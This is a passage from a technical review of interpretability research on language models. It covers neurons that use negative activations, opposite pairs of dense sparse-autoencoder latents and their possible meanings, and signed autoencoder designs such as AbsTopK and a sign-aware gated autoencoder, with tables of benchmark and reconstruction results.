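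One control applied the same change to randomly chosen neurons, again 1% per layer. A second control changed the neurons whose distributions were closest to a Gaussian, and increased their number until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen by the same amount. This required changing 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

Two sets of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE, test syntax. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Eight other tests cover abilities such as answering science questions and common-sense reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a simple average for these eight tests.

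| Model and test | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| Llama, other abilities | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral, other abilities | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
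| Qwen, other abilities | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

Changing random neurons moved the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points. In Llama and Mistral, changing the Wasserstein neurons brought TSE scores close to chance but lowered scores on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar, by only four to five points. The perplexity-matched control left grammar almost intact but did more damage to other abilities. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, and it is good evidence that the damage to syntax was not just a side effect of making the model worse overall.

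The pattern doesn't hold in Qwen, where the Wasserstein intervention did slightly more damage than the control to other abilities as well. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between models. Even in Llama, the pattern failed on one of the eight other tests, TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell further after the Wasserstein intervention than after the control.

Two further results from Llama support the link to syntax. Compared with the perplexity-matched control, the intervention mainly worsened predictions of determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs, not of nouns or main verbs. Most of the damage also came from changing early layers. Changing only the first four raised the error on negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, by 20%.

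Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the negative outputs while keeping their size. For the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons, this raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, more than removing either the negative or the positive values did. They conclude that the sign carries essential information. Reversing the sign may do more damage than removing the negative values partly because changing −0.2 to 0.2 moves an output twice as far as changing it to zero. Still, the result shows that the model needs more than the size of these outputs.

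### Differences within the negative range

The model could use negative values without positive and negative values having opposite meanings. Kong and colleagues studied one Wasserstein neuron in the second MLP block of Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model without gates. From 1,000 random pairs of tokens, they picked the ten whose pre-activations differed most relative to the difference between their inputs. One pair was the preposition "for" and the determiner "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero.

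GELU preserves this kind of difference. A pre-activation of −0.75 gives an output of about −0.17, while −3 gives almost zero, so the neuron separates the two tokens by how far below zero their pre-activations are. Replacing both pre-activations with zero erases the distinction, so the intervention would do damage even if the neuron's positive values were unrelated to its negative ones. The two concepts, preposition and determiner, are also not opposites in any ordinary sense.

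Pairs with two negative values made up at least 30% of the most separated pairs in all but one layer of Pythia 1.4B. In Llama, most pairs had one positive and one negative value, which would fit a two-ended neuron better. The intervention did more grammatical damage in Llama layers with more doubly negative pairs. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because setting negative values to zero affects doubly negative pairs more than any others.

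A pre-activation is a weighted sum over the whole residual stream, so it is negative whenever the stream points away from the neuron's weights, whatever the reason. A negative value therefore does not show that the stream contains a concept with a negative coefficient. The "again" neuron may be an example. Its weights respond to the direction opposite "again", but many of the texts that activate it most strongly have no obvious connection with the word. In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze suggest that unrelated concepts sometimes push the stream towards "minus again" because the model has more concepts than dimensions, and that the neuron corrects this error.

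## Opposite pairs in ordinary sparse autoencoders

A non-negative autoencoder should often split a signed axis into two latents with opposite directions, because the alternatives usually have a higher training loss. Researchers have found such pairs in trained autoencoders, mostly among the dense latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these latents in detail in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

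### How many latents are dense, and how many pair up

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. From it they chose autoencoders with about 16,000 latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They also trained their own TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

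Few latents are dense. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues report a group of 21 latents that makes up 20% of the dense ones, which implies about 105 dense latents in total, or less than 1% of the dictionary. But each is active on more than one token in ten, so an average token activates more than ten of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that scoring an autoencoder by the average interpretability of its latents can be misleading, because a few latents that are often active but hard to interpret barely change the average. They explored weighting each latent by how often it is active.

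To measure pairing, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ a score based on its encoder weights $w_i$ and its decoder direction $d_i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\right]$$

If another latent has nearly opposite encoder weights and a nearly opposite decoder direction, both cosines are close to −1, so their product, the score, is close to 1. For example, cosines of −0.95 and −0.97 give a score of 0.92. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked the two cosines separately and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

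Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9, which means both angles were at least 154 degrees. Sun and colleagues do not give the number of pairs, but the score rose strongly with activation frequency in Gemma Scope and in their TopK autoencoders for both models. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also found that most dense latents have an opposite partner, and that the two are never active on the same token.

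Sign splitting predicts the last finding, since one coefficient cannot be positive and negative at once. But the finding adds little evidence beyond the geometry. If two latents have exactly opposite encoder weights, any token that raises one weighted sum lowers the other by the same amount, so both can be active only if their biases are large enough. The finding is also consistent with two separate one-sided features that never occur together.

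### Why a dense quantity gets two latents

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out when an opposite pair is the best code for a single quantity. Suppose each activation vector is $a\,d$, where $d$ is a unit vector, and the decoder bias is $b\,d$. The latents have to supply the difference, so their L1 norm on that token is $|a - b|$. Its average is smallest when $b$ is the median of $a$.

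If more than half of all tokens share either the lowest or the highest value of $a$, the median is that value, so every other token is on the same side of the bias and one latent is enough. Otherwise, tokens fall on both sides, and the autoencoder needs an opposite pair. The earlier example in which 90% of texts were formal therefore needed one latent, while the one with 10% of tokens at each pole and the rest at zero needed two. Dorrell also proves that a third latent never helps in one dimension, even if some tokens form a distant cluster. These results are for the best possible code with a very small sparsity penalty, and a trained encoder may not reach that code.

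With the bias at the median, at most half of the tokens are on each side, so neither latent should be active on more than 50% of them. Dorrell notes that this matches the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. They give 10 to 50% as the usual range, but they also mention earlier reports of latents active on more than 50% of tokens.

Sun and colleagues and the workshop paper both found that some dense latents point along the same line as the decoder bias. This would happen if the bias contained the median of each dense quantity, because a quantity with a median far from zero would add a large component to the bias along its own direction.

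An autoencoder can learn an opposite pair even when the model's own coefficient is never negative. Suppose a model stores a token's position in the text as a number spread evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With the bias at 0, one latent can represent this number with an average L1 of 0.5. Moving the bias to 0.5 and using one latent for early positions and another for late ones reduces the average to 0.25, so the autoencoder would learn the pair.

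### Removing the dense subspace

Dense latents could also be a by-product of training, with no counterpart in the language model. Sun and colleagues tested this at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained a TopK autoencoder and collected its dense latents.
2. They found the subspace that these latents span, which contains every weighted sum of their directions, and set the part of each activation vector inside it to zero.
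3. They trained a new autoencoder on what was left of the activations.
4. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an equally large set of latents that were not dense.

The new autoencoder learned very few dense latents, whereas the control autoencoder still learned many, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new autoencoder should have learned new ones in the remaining directions. The number of dense latents also levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training does not seem likely to remove them.

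This is good evidence that the dense latents reflect something in the activations. But the control matched only the number of latents removed and not the variance, which is a weakness. Directions active on many tokens probably carry more variance than the same number of rarely active ones, so the main experiment probably removed much more of the signal than the control did. A control that removed equal variance would separate the effect of density from the effect of removing more variance.

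The experiment also can't distinguish a signed axis from two opposite one-sided features, because setting the component along a line to zero removes both ends at once, whatever each end represents.

### What the dense directions track

Sun and colleagues then looked in every layer for the signals behind the dense latents and described six kinds. The table gives the test they used to assign latents to each kind.

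| Kind | Signal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation with the distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | The topic currently active in a particular text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten weakest output directions |
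| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or most suppressed share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Word class predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

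Position is always relevant to predicting the next token, since the chance of a full stop depends on how far into the sentence it is. Latents for position in the sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. The paragraph latents were unaffected by artificial line breaks, so they seem to follow real paragraphs and not just newline characters. These directions run from early to late, but the model may store only a distance from the start, as in the example above.

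The meaningful-word latents come closer to a contrast between two classes. In one early-layer pair, the first latent was active on words with a lot of content, and its partner on function words such as "the" and "in". But the partner was also active on proper names, which carry plenty of content, so it is not a clean opposite of the first latent.

Alphabet latents have no opposite concept. One of them raises or lowers the probability of tokens that start with R. Reversing it would reverse that effect, but no letter is the opposite of R. Sun and colleagues found 114 such latents in the last layer, 21 of them dense. Their pairing scores varied widely, so this group includes latents without a close opposite.

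The nullspace latents lie in directions that have little direct effect on the model's choice of token. One pair was strongly correlated with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. When Sun and colleagues removed the variation along this pair's line, entropy fell. It fell much less when they froze the scaling factor of RMSNorm, a step that divides the activation vector by its overall size before the model reads it. This suggests that the model adjusts its confidence by changing the vector's size. But if the rest of the vector is perpendicular to the line, the size depends on the square of the coefficient, so coefficients of 3 and −3 would have the same effect. Even a pair linked to confidence may not have a "confident" sign and an "uncertain" one.

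### Pairs whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents occur mainly in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. In one document, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another document, the same latent was active on healthcare and its opposite on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. They then had the model continue the text, once normally and once steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the component along the pair and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier activation. Another language model labelled each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the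 second's, or unclear.

Because a normal continuation might already favour one side, they counted only the cases where steering changed the verdict. For several pairs, most changes went the intended way, including 81.5% of the changes for one pair in layer 13. For 11 of the best pairs, the judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when given phrases from the same text, but 53 to 80% when given phrases from other texts.

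Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such a line as a register to mark which of the current topics is active. A high unclear rate with phrases from other texts is only limited evidence against a fixed meaning, because a continuation about casinos would not resemble phrases about healthcare even if the latent had one abstract meaning covering both. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such a meaning is hard to rule out. If the register account is right, the model uses both signs of the direction, but neither sign has a fixed meaning, and the two topics need not be opposites in any text.

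### One axis, or a rotated basis

An opposite pair also does not have to lie along a direction the model uses. If two dense quantities form the round Gaussian cloud described earlier, every rotation of the axes gives the same loss. An autoencoder could then learn pairs that mix the two quantities, and every latent could still have an exact opposite and a pairing score of 1.

Sparser data can determine which axes a dictionary learns. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, where each point lies on only one axis. Only four latents were ever active, one for each arm of the cross.

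Repeated training runs suggest that rotation is a real problem for dense latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that different random starting points gave the same dense subspace but different dense latents. The difference in latents is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary latents often differ between runs too. Combined with the stable subspace, though, it is what we would expect if the data determined the subspace and left the axes within it partly to chance.

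Sun and colleagues also warn that dense latents occur together so often that a dictionary can span the model's dense features without lining up with any of them. Even a badly rotated latent would pass their tests. If position and another quantity were independent and Gaussian with equal variance, a direction about 65 degrees from the position axis would still have a rank correlation of 0.4 with position. Sun and colleagues found that latents correlated with the distance from the last full stop were also correlated with the distance from the last line break, and suggest that some may be mixtures of the two.

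The top principal component is a partial exception. One opposite pair consistently reconstructed most of it, and the pair persisted when the dictionary size or L0 changed. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a short workshop paper, also reports that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. But in Sun and colleagues' analysis, even the top five components accounted for little of the other latents' length. The latents aligned with the top component were also hard to interpret, so their stability doesn't show that their direction is meaningful.

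In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues left the dense part undivided by placing a small, 24-dimensional linear channel beside the autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The latents then only had to reconstruct what the channel missed, which cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Rotating the 24 dimensions would not change the channel's output, so reconstructing what most of the dense latents had captured does not require particular axes. The model may still use particular axes within that space, but the autoencoder's need for dense latents is not evidence that the model does.

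The absorbed part was important to the model. Removing it raised the next-token loss 7.5-fold. Removing the top 24 principal directions raised the loss 2.8-fold, even though the two subspaces were nearly identical. Deng and colleagues also found that accuracy in classifying exam questions by topic fell from 98.7% to chance without the absorbed part. They conclude that a sparse dictionary represents this part of the activations inefficiently.

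This dispute affects how researchers should train autoencoders. The post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes a new penalty against dense latents. One reader objected in a comment that these latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features.

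A signed autoencoder would not show whether a pair marks a real axis. Dorrell, citing Sun and colleagues, writes that the pairs disappear with AbsTopK. Sign splitting predicts this, but the pairs should disappear even if they don't mark real axes, because one signed latent can replace an exact pair along any line, including a rotated one.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features rather than dense features. Sign splitting is therefore most plausible for a single dense quantity that researchers can identify by independent measurement, such as position, though even then the pair may be rotated.

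### Latents for words with opposite meanings

The studies of dense latents start from geometry and then look for a meaning. An informal study of Gemma Scope did the reverse, starting with 20 pairs of opposite concepts, such as happy and sad, and looking for latents that matched them in layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It searched the short, automatically generated descriptions of each latent on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoders, and kept every latent that matched a concept.

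For each pair of concepts, the study compared every latent for one concept with every latent for the other. It computed the cosines separately for encoder weights and decoder directions, and recorded the highest, lowest and average values. Twenty random pairs served as a control. If the autoencoder had split signed axes into opposite latents, the cosines should have been close to −1. Instead, the average was close to that of the random pairs in both layers. A few pairs stood out, but they showed no consistent pattern.

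The study also searched the whole dictionary for the most opposite decoder directions. These included the following pairs.

| Layer | Cosine | First latent's label | Second latent's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in phrases or titles | Questions and conversions about measurements |
| 10 | −0.962 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies and their influence on life |
| 20 | −0.992 | The beginning of a text | Technical jargon and programming terms |
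| 20 | −0.990 | The beginning of a document | Verbs, often in medical or technical texts |

The dictionaries therefore contain nearly exact opposites, but their labels seem unrelated. The pairs could be accidental opposites like those in the toy models, or the labels could be wrong. The study does not report how often these latents are active, but their geometry resembles that of the dense pairs, and two of the labels suggest position.

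Automatic labels are especially unreliable for dense latents. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe one dense latent ten times, each time from five examples in a single text. The descriptions ranged from a rock band to childhood trauma. When the examples came from different texts, the descriptions became vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The two ends of one dense axis could easily receive labels as different as those in the table.

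Matching latents to opposite words has the same weakness, though probably to a lesser degree. The study relied on the descriptions and did not report checking them against the texts that activate each latent. Its one positive control compared each latent's encoder weights with its decoder direction. For the latents matched to opposites, the average cosines were 0.72 in layer 10 and 0.76 in layer 20. This shows that the method can detect a known relationship between vectors, but not that the "sadness" latent represents sadness.

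A small steering test gives more direct evidence about one pair, "happy" and "sad". The model answered "How are you?" 20 times under each condition, and GPT-4o compared the answers with unsteered ones. Adding the "happy" latent made 7 answers happy, and adding the "sad" latent made 8 sad. Subtracting "happy" made only 2 answers sad and 3 happy, and left 15 unchanged. If the pair formed a signed axis with its neutral point in the middle, subtracting "happy" should have produced sadness. The result fits two one-sided features better, but a test with one prompt and 20 answers per condition can't rule out a signed axis on which the subtraction was too weak.

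Cosines near zero do not rule out a signed axis either. "Happy" and "sad" could share an emotion component, as "man" and "woman" shared a "person" component in the earlier example. There, sparsity favoured two perpendicular latents even though the model had a gender axis.

A shared component could also explain why structural signals come in opposite pairs while word meanings usually do not. Every token has a position, so the middle of the position scale lies on the line between early and late. Most tokens express no emotion, and their activations may lie well off the line between happy and sad. If so, the best code for position is an opposite pair, while the best code for happy and sad is two latents that both point away from tokens that express no emotion.

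The low pairing scores of rarer latents are still evidence against the view that many meanings lie on signed axes whose poles share nothing else and are both common enough to get their own latents. If that view were right, the dictionary should contain many sparse opposite pairs, but Sun and colleagues found high scores mainly among the dense latents, which make up less than 1% of the dictionary in the layer where their figures allow a count.

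## Sparse autoencoders that allow negative activations

An autoencoder that allows negative activations can store an opposite pair in one latent instead of two, which frees a latent for something else. Zhu and colleagues designed AbsTopK to do this and reported that it reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU. Two other groups have since trained AbsTopK, and each found that a non-negative autoencoder reconstructed some real activations more accurately than AbsTopK did.

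### AbsTopK on four language models

In their October 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues trained all three designs on activations from middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each autoencoder had 16 latents per activation dimension. The number of active latents, $k$, was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, for example 256 for Qwen's 2,560. They also measured the error at lower $k$.

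AbsTopK had the lowest error at most of these values and preserved the models' predictions best, but the preprint shows this only in plots. The comparison with JumpReLU is less certain than the one with TopK, because Zhu and colleagues varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting its threshold by hand. If they changed it after training, the rest of the autoencoder was trained with a different threshold.

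They then ran six tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, on two layers of each model.

| Test | What it measures | Settings where AbsTopK scored best, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents classify texts, for example by topic or language | 6 |
| Absorption | How rarely one latent takes over another's role, as when a latent for "short" also covers "starts with B" | 6, plus a tie |
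| Spurious correlation removal | Whether setting latents to zero removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | 8 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether setting the latents for one class to zero harms only the classifier for that class | 8 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one fact about something, such as a city's country, leaves other facts unchanged | 6 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but not other abilities | 6 |

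AbsTopK therefore came first in 40 of the 48 comparisons, not in all 48 as stated in the preprint's text. Many of the differences are only a few hundredths, and the variation between training runs is unknown because each comparison has only one value.

The advantage was most consistent in the two tests that set latents to zero. This may be because setting one signed latent to zero removes both ends of an axis, but Zhu and colleagues don't report what the latents in these tests represented. Wieciech and colleagues used neither test because a 2026 audit had raised doubts about the tests' reliability.

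The unlearning test sets the chosen latents to a negative value whenever they activate. This is a different intervention for each design, because a non-negative latent never takes a negative value during training, while a signed latent's negative values may already represent something.

### Steering with AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B to behave more safely on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to see how much steering damaged the models. Each cell below gives the HarmBench score, then the MMLU score, and higher is better for both. Without steering, Qwen scored 17.0 and 77.3, and Gemma scored 19.0 and 52.2.

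| Model and layer | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

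AbsTopK beat difference-in-means on HarmBench only at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B. Difference-in-means was ahead by 0.3 to 1.0 points in the other three settings, while AbsTopK matched or slightly exceeded it on MMLU. AbsTopK scored higher than the two non-negative autoencoders, by 0.4 to 3.1 points on HarmBench and 0.7 to 2.8 points on MMLU.

Stronger steering usually makes a model safer but less capable, so a fair comparison should test each method at several strengths. Zhu and colleagues report only one and don't explain how they chose it, so the smaller differences between methods aren't enough to rank them. They also steered the models only towards safer behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering a latent in the other direction would have the opposite effect.

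Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the two-ended structure of many concepts. But to support the claim that many directions are "inherently bidirectional", they cite a 2022 paper about segmenting three-dimensional scans of scenes, not about language models. They also mention word analogies such as king and queen, and theoretical work on linear representations. Neither shows how many of a language model's directions have two meaningful ends.

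### Learned thresholds on both sides

The sign-aware gated autoencoder by Wieciech and colleagues lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, whereas AbsTopK fixes it. It extends the Gated SAE, a non-negative design from 2024 that selects which latents are active separately from computing their values. An L1 penalty shrinks every active value, but the Gated SAE avoids this by applying its sparsity penalty only to the selection step.

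For each latent, the encoder first measures how far the activation vector extends along the latent's decoder direction, and then computes a gate value:

$$t_i = d_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}), \qquad \pi_i = \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i$$

The gate has a positive threshold $\delta_i^+$ and a negative one $-\delta_i^-$. Between the two, the latent is inactive. The full activation function, which Wieciech and colleagues call Bi-Jump-ReLU, is

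$$a_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i^+ t_i + m_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > \delta_i^+ \\ -\mathrm{ReLU}(-g_i^- t_i + m_i) & \text{if } \pi_i < -\delta_i^- \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g_i^+$, $g_i^-$ and $m_i$ are learned numbers that set the size of the activation. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, $\alpha_i$ and the two gains are 1, and $\beta_i$ and $m_i$ are 0. Values of 2, −2 and 0.3 for $t_i$ then give activations of 2, −2 and 0. Soft thresholding, the signed function that an L1 penalty produces, would give 1.5, −1.5 and 0.

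An on-off decision has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the reconstruction error does little to train the gate. The loss therefore includes an auxiliary term, the error when the autoencoder reconstructs the activation vector using only the amounts by which the gate values pass their thresholds, with the decoder held fixed. This term trains the gate to respond to useful directions without changing those directions.

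### How many opposite pairs would justify signed latents

Wieciech and colleagues also calculate when a signed dictionary needs fewer parameters. Suppose a non-negative dictionary has $H$ latents, one for each feature, and a fraction $p$ of the features belongs to exactly opposite pairs. A signed dictionary then needs

$$H_\pm = H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

latents. Each signed latent needs three extra numbers: two thresholds and a second gain. If a direction has $d$ coordinates and we ignore the few other numbers that both designs need, the signed dictionary is smaller when

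$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)(d + 3) < d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{6}{d + 3}$$

With 2,048 dimensions, as in both of their language models, the break-even value of $p$ is about 0.29%. (An appendix to the paper prints 2 instead of 6 in this formula, but the algebra gives 6.)

The threshold is low because three numbers are few compared with 2,048. It doesn't measure how common opposite pairs are. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, 0.29% is 48 pairs. If 10% of the features were in pairs, a signed dictionary would need only 5% fewer latents. It could be half as wide only if every feature had an exact opposite.

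A signed latent can also represent two features that are not exactly opposite, but less accurately. Suppose two features are equally common, never occur together and have directions with cosine $c \le 0$. Wieciech and colleagues show that the best single line loses a share $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, 25% for a cosine of −0.5 and 50% for directions at right angles. Training should therefore favour pairing features with opposite directions, whether or not their meanings are related.

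### Synthetic tests

Wieciech and colleagues first tested their design on artificial data with a known set of signed axes. They built 512-dimensional vectors from 128 random directions and added a little noise. Each direction was active in 5% of the examples, with a positive coefficient 70% of the time and a negative one otherwise.

The table shows the results for four autoencoders with similar L0. The last two columns give the multiplier that brings the recovered coefficients closest to the true ones. A perfect result is 1.

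| Autoencoder | Latents | Mean squared error | Factor, positive side | Factor, negative side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, non-negative | 128 | 0.01298 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Gated, non-negative | 256 | 0.00996 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed, soft thresholding | 128 | 0.01109 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 0.00996 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The signed gated autoencoder matched the error of a non-negative one with twice as many latents. Both errors are close to the variance of the noise, 0.01, so neither left much of the signal unexplained. With only 128 latents, the non-negative autoencoder could not cover both ends of every axis and failed to recover the negative coefficients. Soft thresholding recovered both signs but made the coefficients about 20% too small, so allowing negative values was not enough to recover the coefficients accurately.

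In a second test, Wieciech and colleagues placed 16 opposite pairs of directions in a plane. When two or more pairs were active at once, fewer than 5% of the pairs ended up in a single latent with consistent signs. This is an extreme case, because any two of the 16 axes can together produce any point in the plane, so it is hard for any autoencoder to identify the right two. They therefore claim that one latent can represent both directions of a pair only when few features are active at once.

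A third test simulated 1,024 sensors to measure whether an autoencoder could detect unusual readings and identify their sign. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the signed design detected more than 99% of the anomalies, while non-negative ones did little better than chance. However, the directions of these anomalies came from another signed autoencoder trained on the same data. When Wieciech and colleagues used random directions or principal components instead, every design performed near chance, even when the non-negative ones had twice as many latents. The first result therefore depended on using directions that a signed autoencoder had already learned.

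### Half as many latents at six sites

Wieciech and colleagues also used real activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, recording the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream in a middle layer of each model. They compared a signed autoencoder with 16,384 latents against non-negative gated autoencoders with 32,768 and 16,384 latents, training each from three random starting points.

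The table shows the signed autoencoder's result minus the non-negative autoencoder's at an L0 of 64. The signed autoencoder did better where the difference in R-squared is positive or the difference in dead latents is negative.

| Site | R-squared, against twice the latents | Dead share, against twice the latents | R-squared, against equal latents | Dead share, against equal latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
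| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

Over the whole range of sparsity, the signed autoencoder's R-squared stayed within 0.025 of that of the non-negative autoencoder with twice as many latents. The largest deficit was on the attention output of SmolLM3-3B at high L0. On both attention outputs, the signed autoencoder matched or beat the larger one only when few latents were active (L0 below about 23 in Pythia-1B and 39 in SmolLM3-3B).

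Dead latents may explain this result without most features coming in opposite pairs, even though the formula allows half the width only if all of them do. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, 73.7% of the 32,768 non-negative latents were dead, which left about 8,600 working. The non-negative autoencoder with 16,384 latents also had about 8,600 working ones, so doubling its width had added almost none. Nearly all of the 16,384 signed latents were working, so the signed autoencoder had about twice as many working latents as the non-negative one that was twice as wide.

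Results from the residual stream of Pythia-1B support this explanation, because signed and non-negative autoencoders of equal width had similar shares of dead latents and almost the same R-squared. Results from the attention outputs don't fit as well. The signed autoencoder had far fewer dead latents there but was slightly less accurate, so having more working latents does not guarantee a better reconstruction.

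Wieciech and colleagues also gave the signed design some extra tuning in the comparison. They chose its starting thresholds separately for each site and kept them fixed for the first 17.8% of training. At one site, the half-width autoencoder used a special reset for dead latents.

### Ablations and a training collapse

Wieciech and colleagues tested individual parts of the design on Pythia-1B's MLP output, using autoencoders with 32,768 latents. The full version had an R-squared of 0.741, compared with 0.711 for the non-negative gated autoencoder. Without the auxiliary error, the average number of active latents per token never rose above about two, and 98% of the latents were dead.

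Giving both signs the same gain changed R-squared by only 0.0015, so the separate gains made almost no difference. Separate thresholds are redundant in principle, because changing the gate's constant $\beta_i$ has the same effect. For example, thresholds of 1 and −0.6 with $\beta_i = 0$ are equivalent to thresholds of 0.8 and −0.8 with $\beta_i = -0.2$. Wieciech and colleagues therefore recommend a simpler version with one gain and one threshold, which lowers the break-even value of $p$ to about 0.10%.

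The full-width signed autoencoder failed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, its average R-squared was about zero, no better than predicting the mean activation, while every other design stayed at 0.99 or above. In the worst run, R-squared fell to −4.3. The collapse typically began within a few steps of when training started to adjust the thresholds. Wieciech and colleagues made 12 new runs, three with the original settings and nine that started this adjustment earlier or gave the auxiliary error less weight, and all 12 collapsed.

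Resetting a dead latent's threshold whenever training revived it prevented the collapse, although four of 16 full-width pilot runs with resets still deteriorated. At this site, the successful half-width autoencoder used resets and the failed full-width one did not. Some half-width pilots without resets also collapsed, so the smaller width did not prevent collapse.

Wieciech and colleagues recommend these resets together with low starting thresholds, but a single setting may not suit every site. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, a starting threshold of 0.001 lowered R-squared to 0.715 and raised the share of dead latents to 27%, and they recommend values between 0.1 and 1 there.

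### How many latents use both signs

A signed latent can behave like a non-negative one if it only activates with one sign. Wieciech and colleagues counted a latent as two-sided if each sign occurred on at least 32 held-out tokens, with enough variation to estimate its scale. The share of two-sided latents ranged from 0.039 to 0.767 across autoencoders. The lowest share came from an autoencoder whose training had collapsed, the full-width one on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. The highest came from the half-width autoencoder on the same model's MLP output.

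| Half-width signed autoencoder | Share of latents active on both sides |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | 0.767 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 0.481 |
| Pythia-1B, MLP | 0.283 |
| The other three sites | 0.082 to 0.322 |

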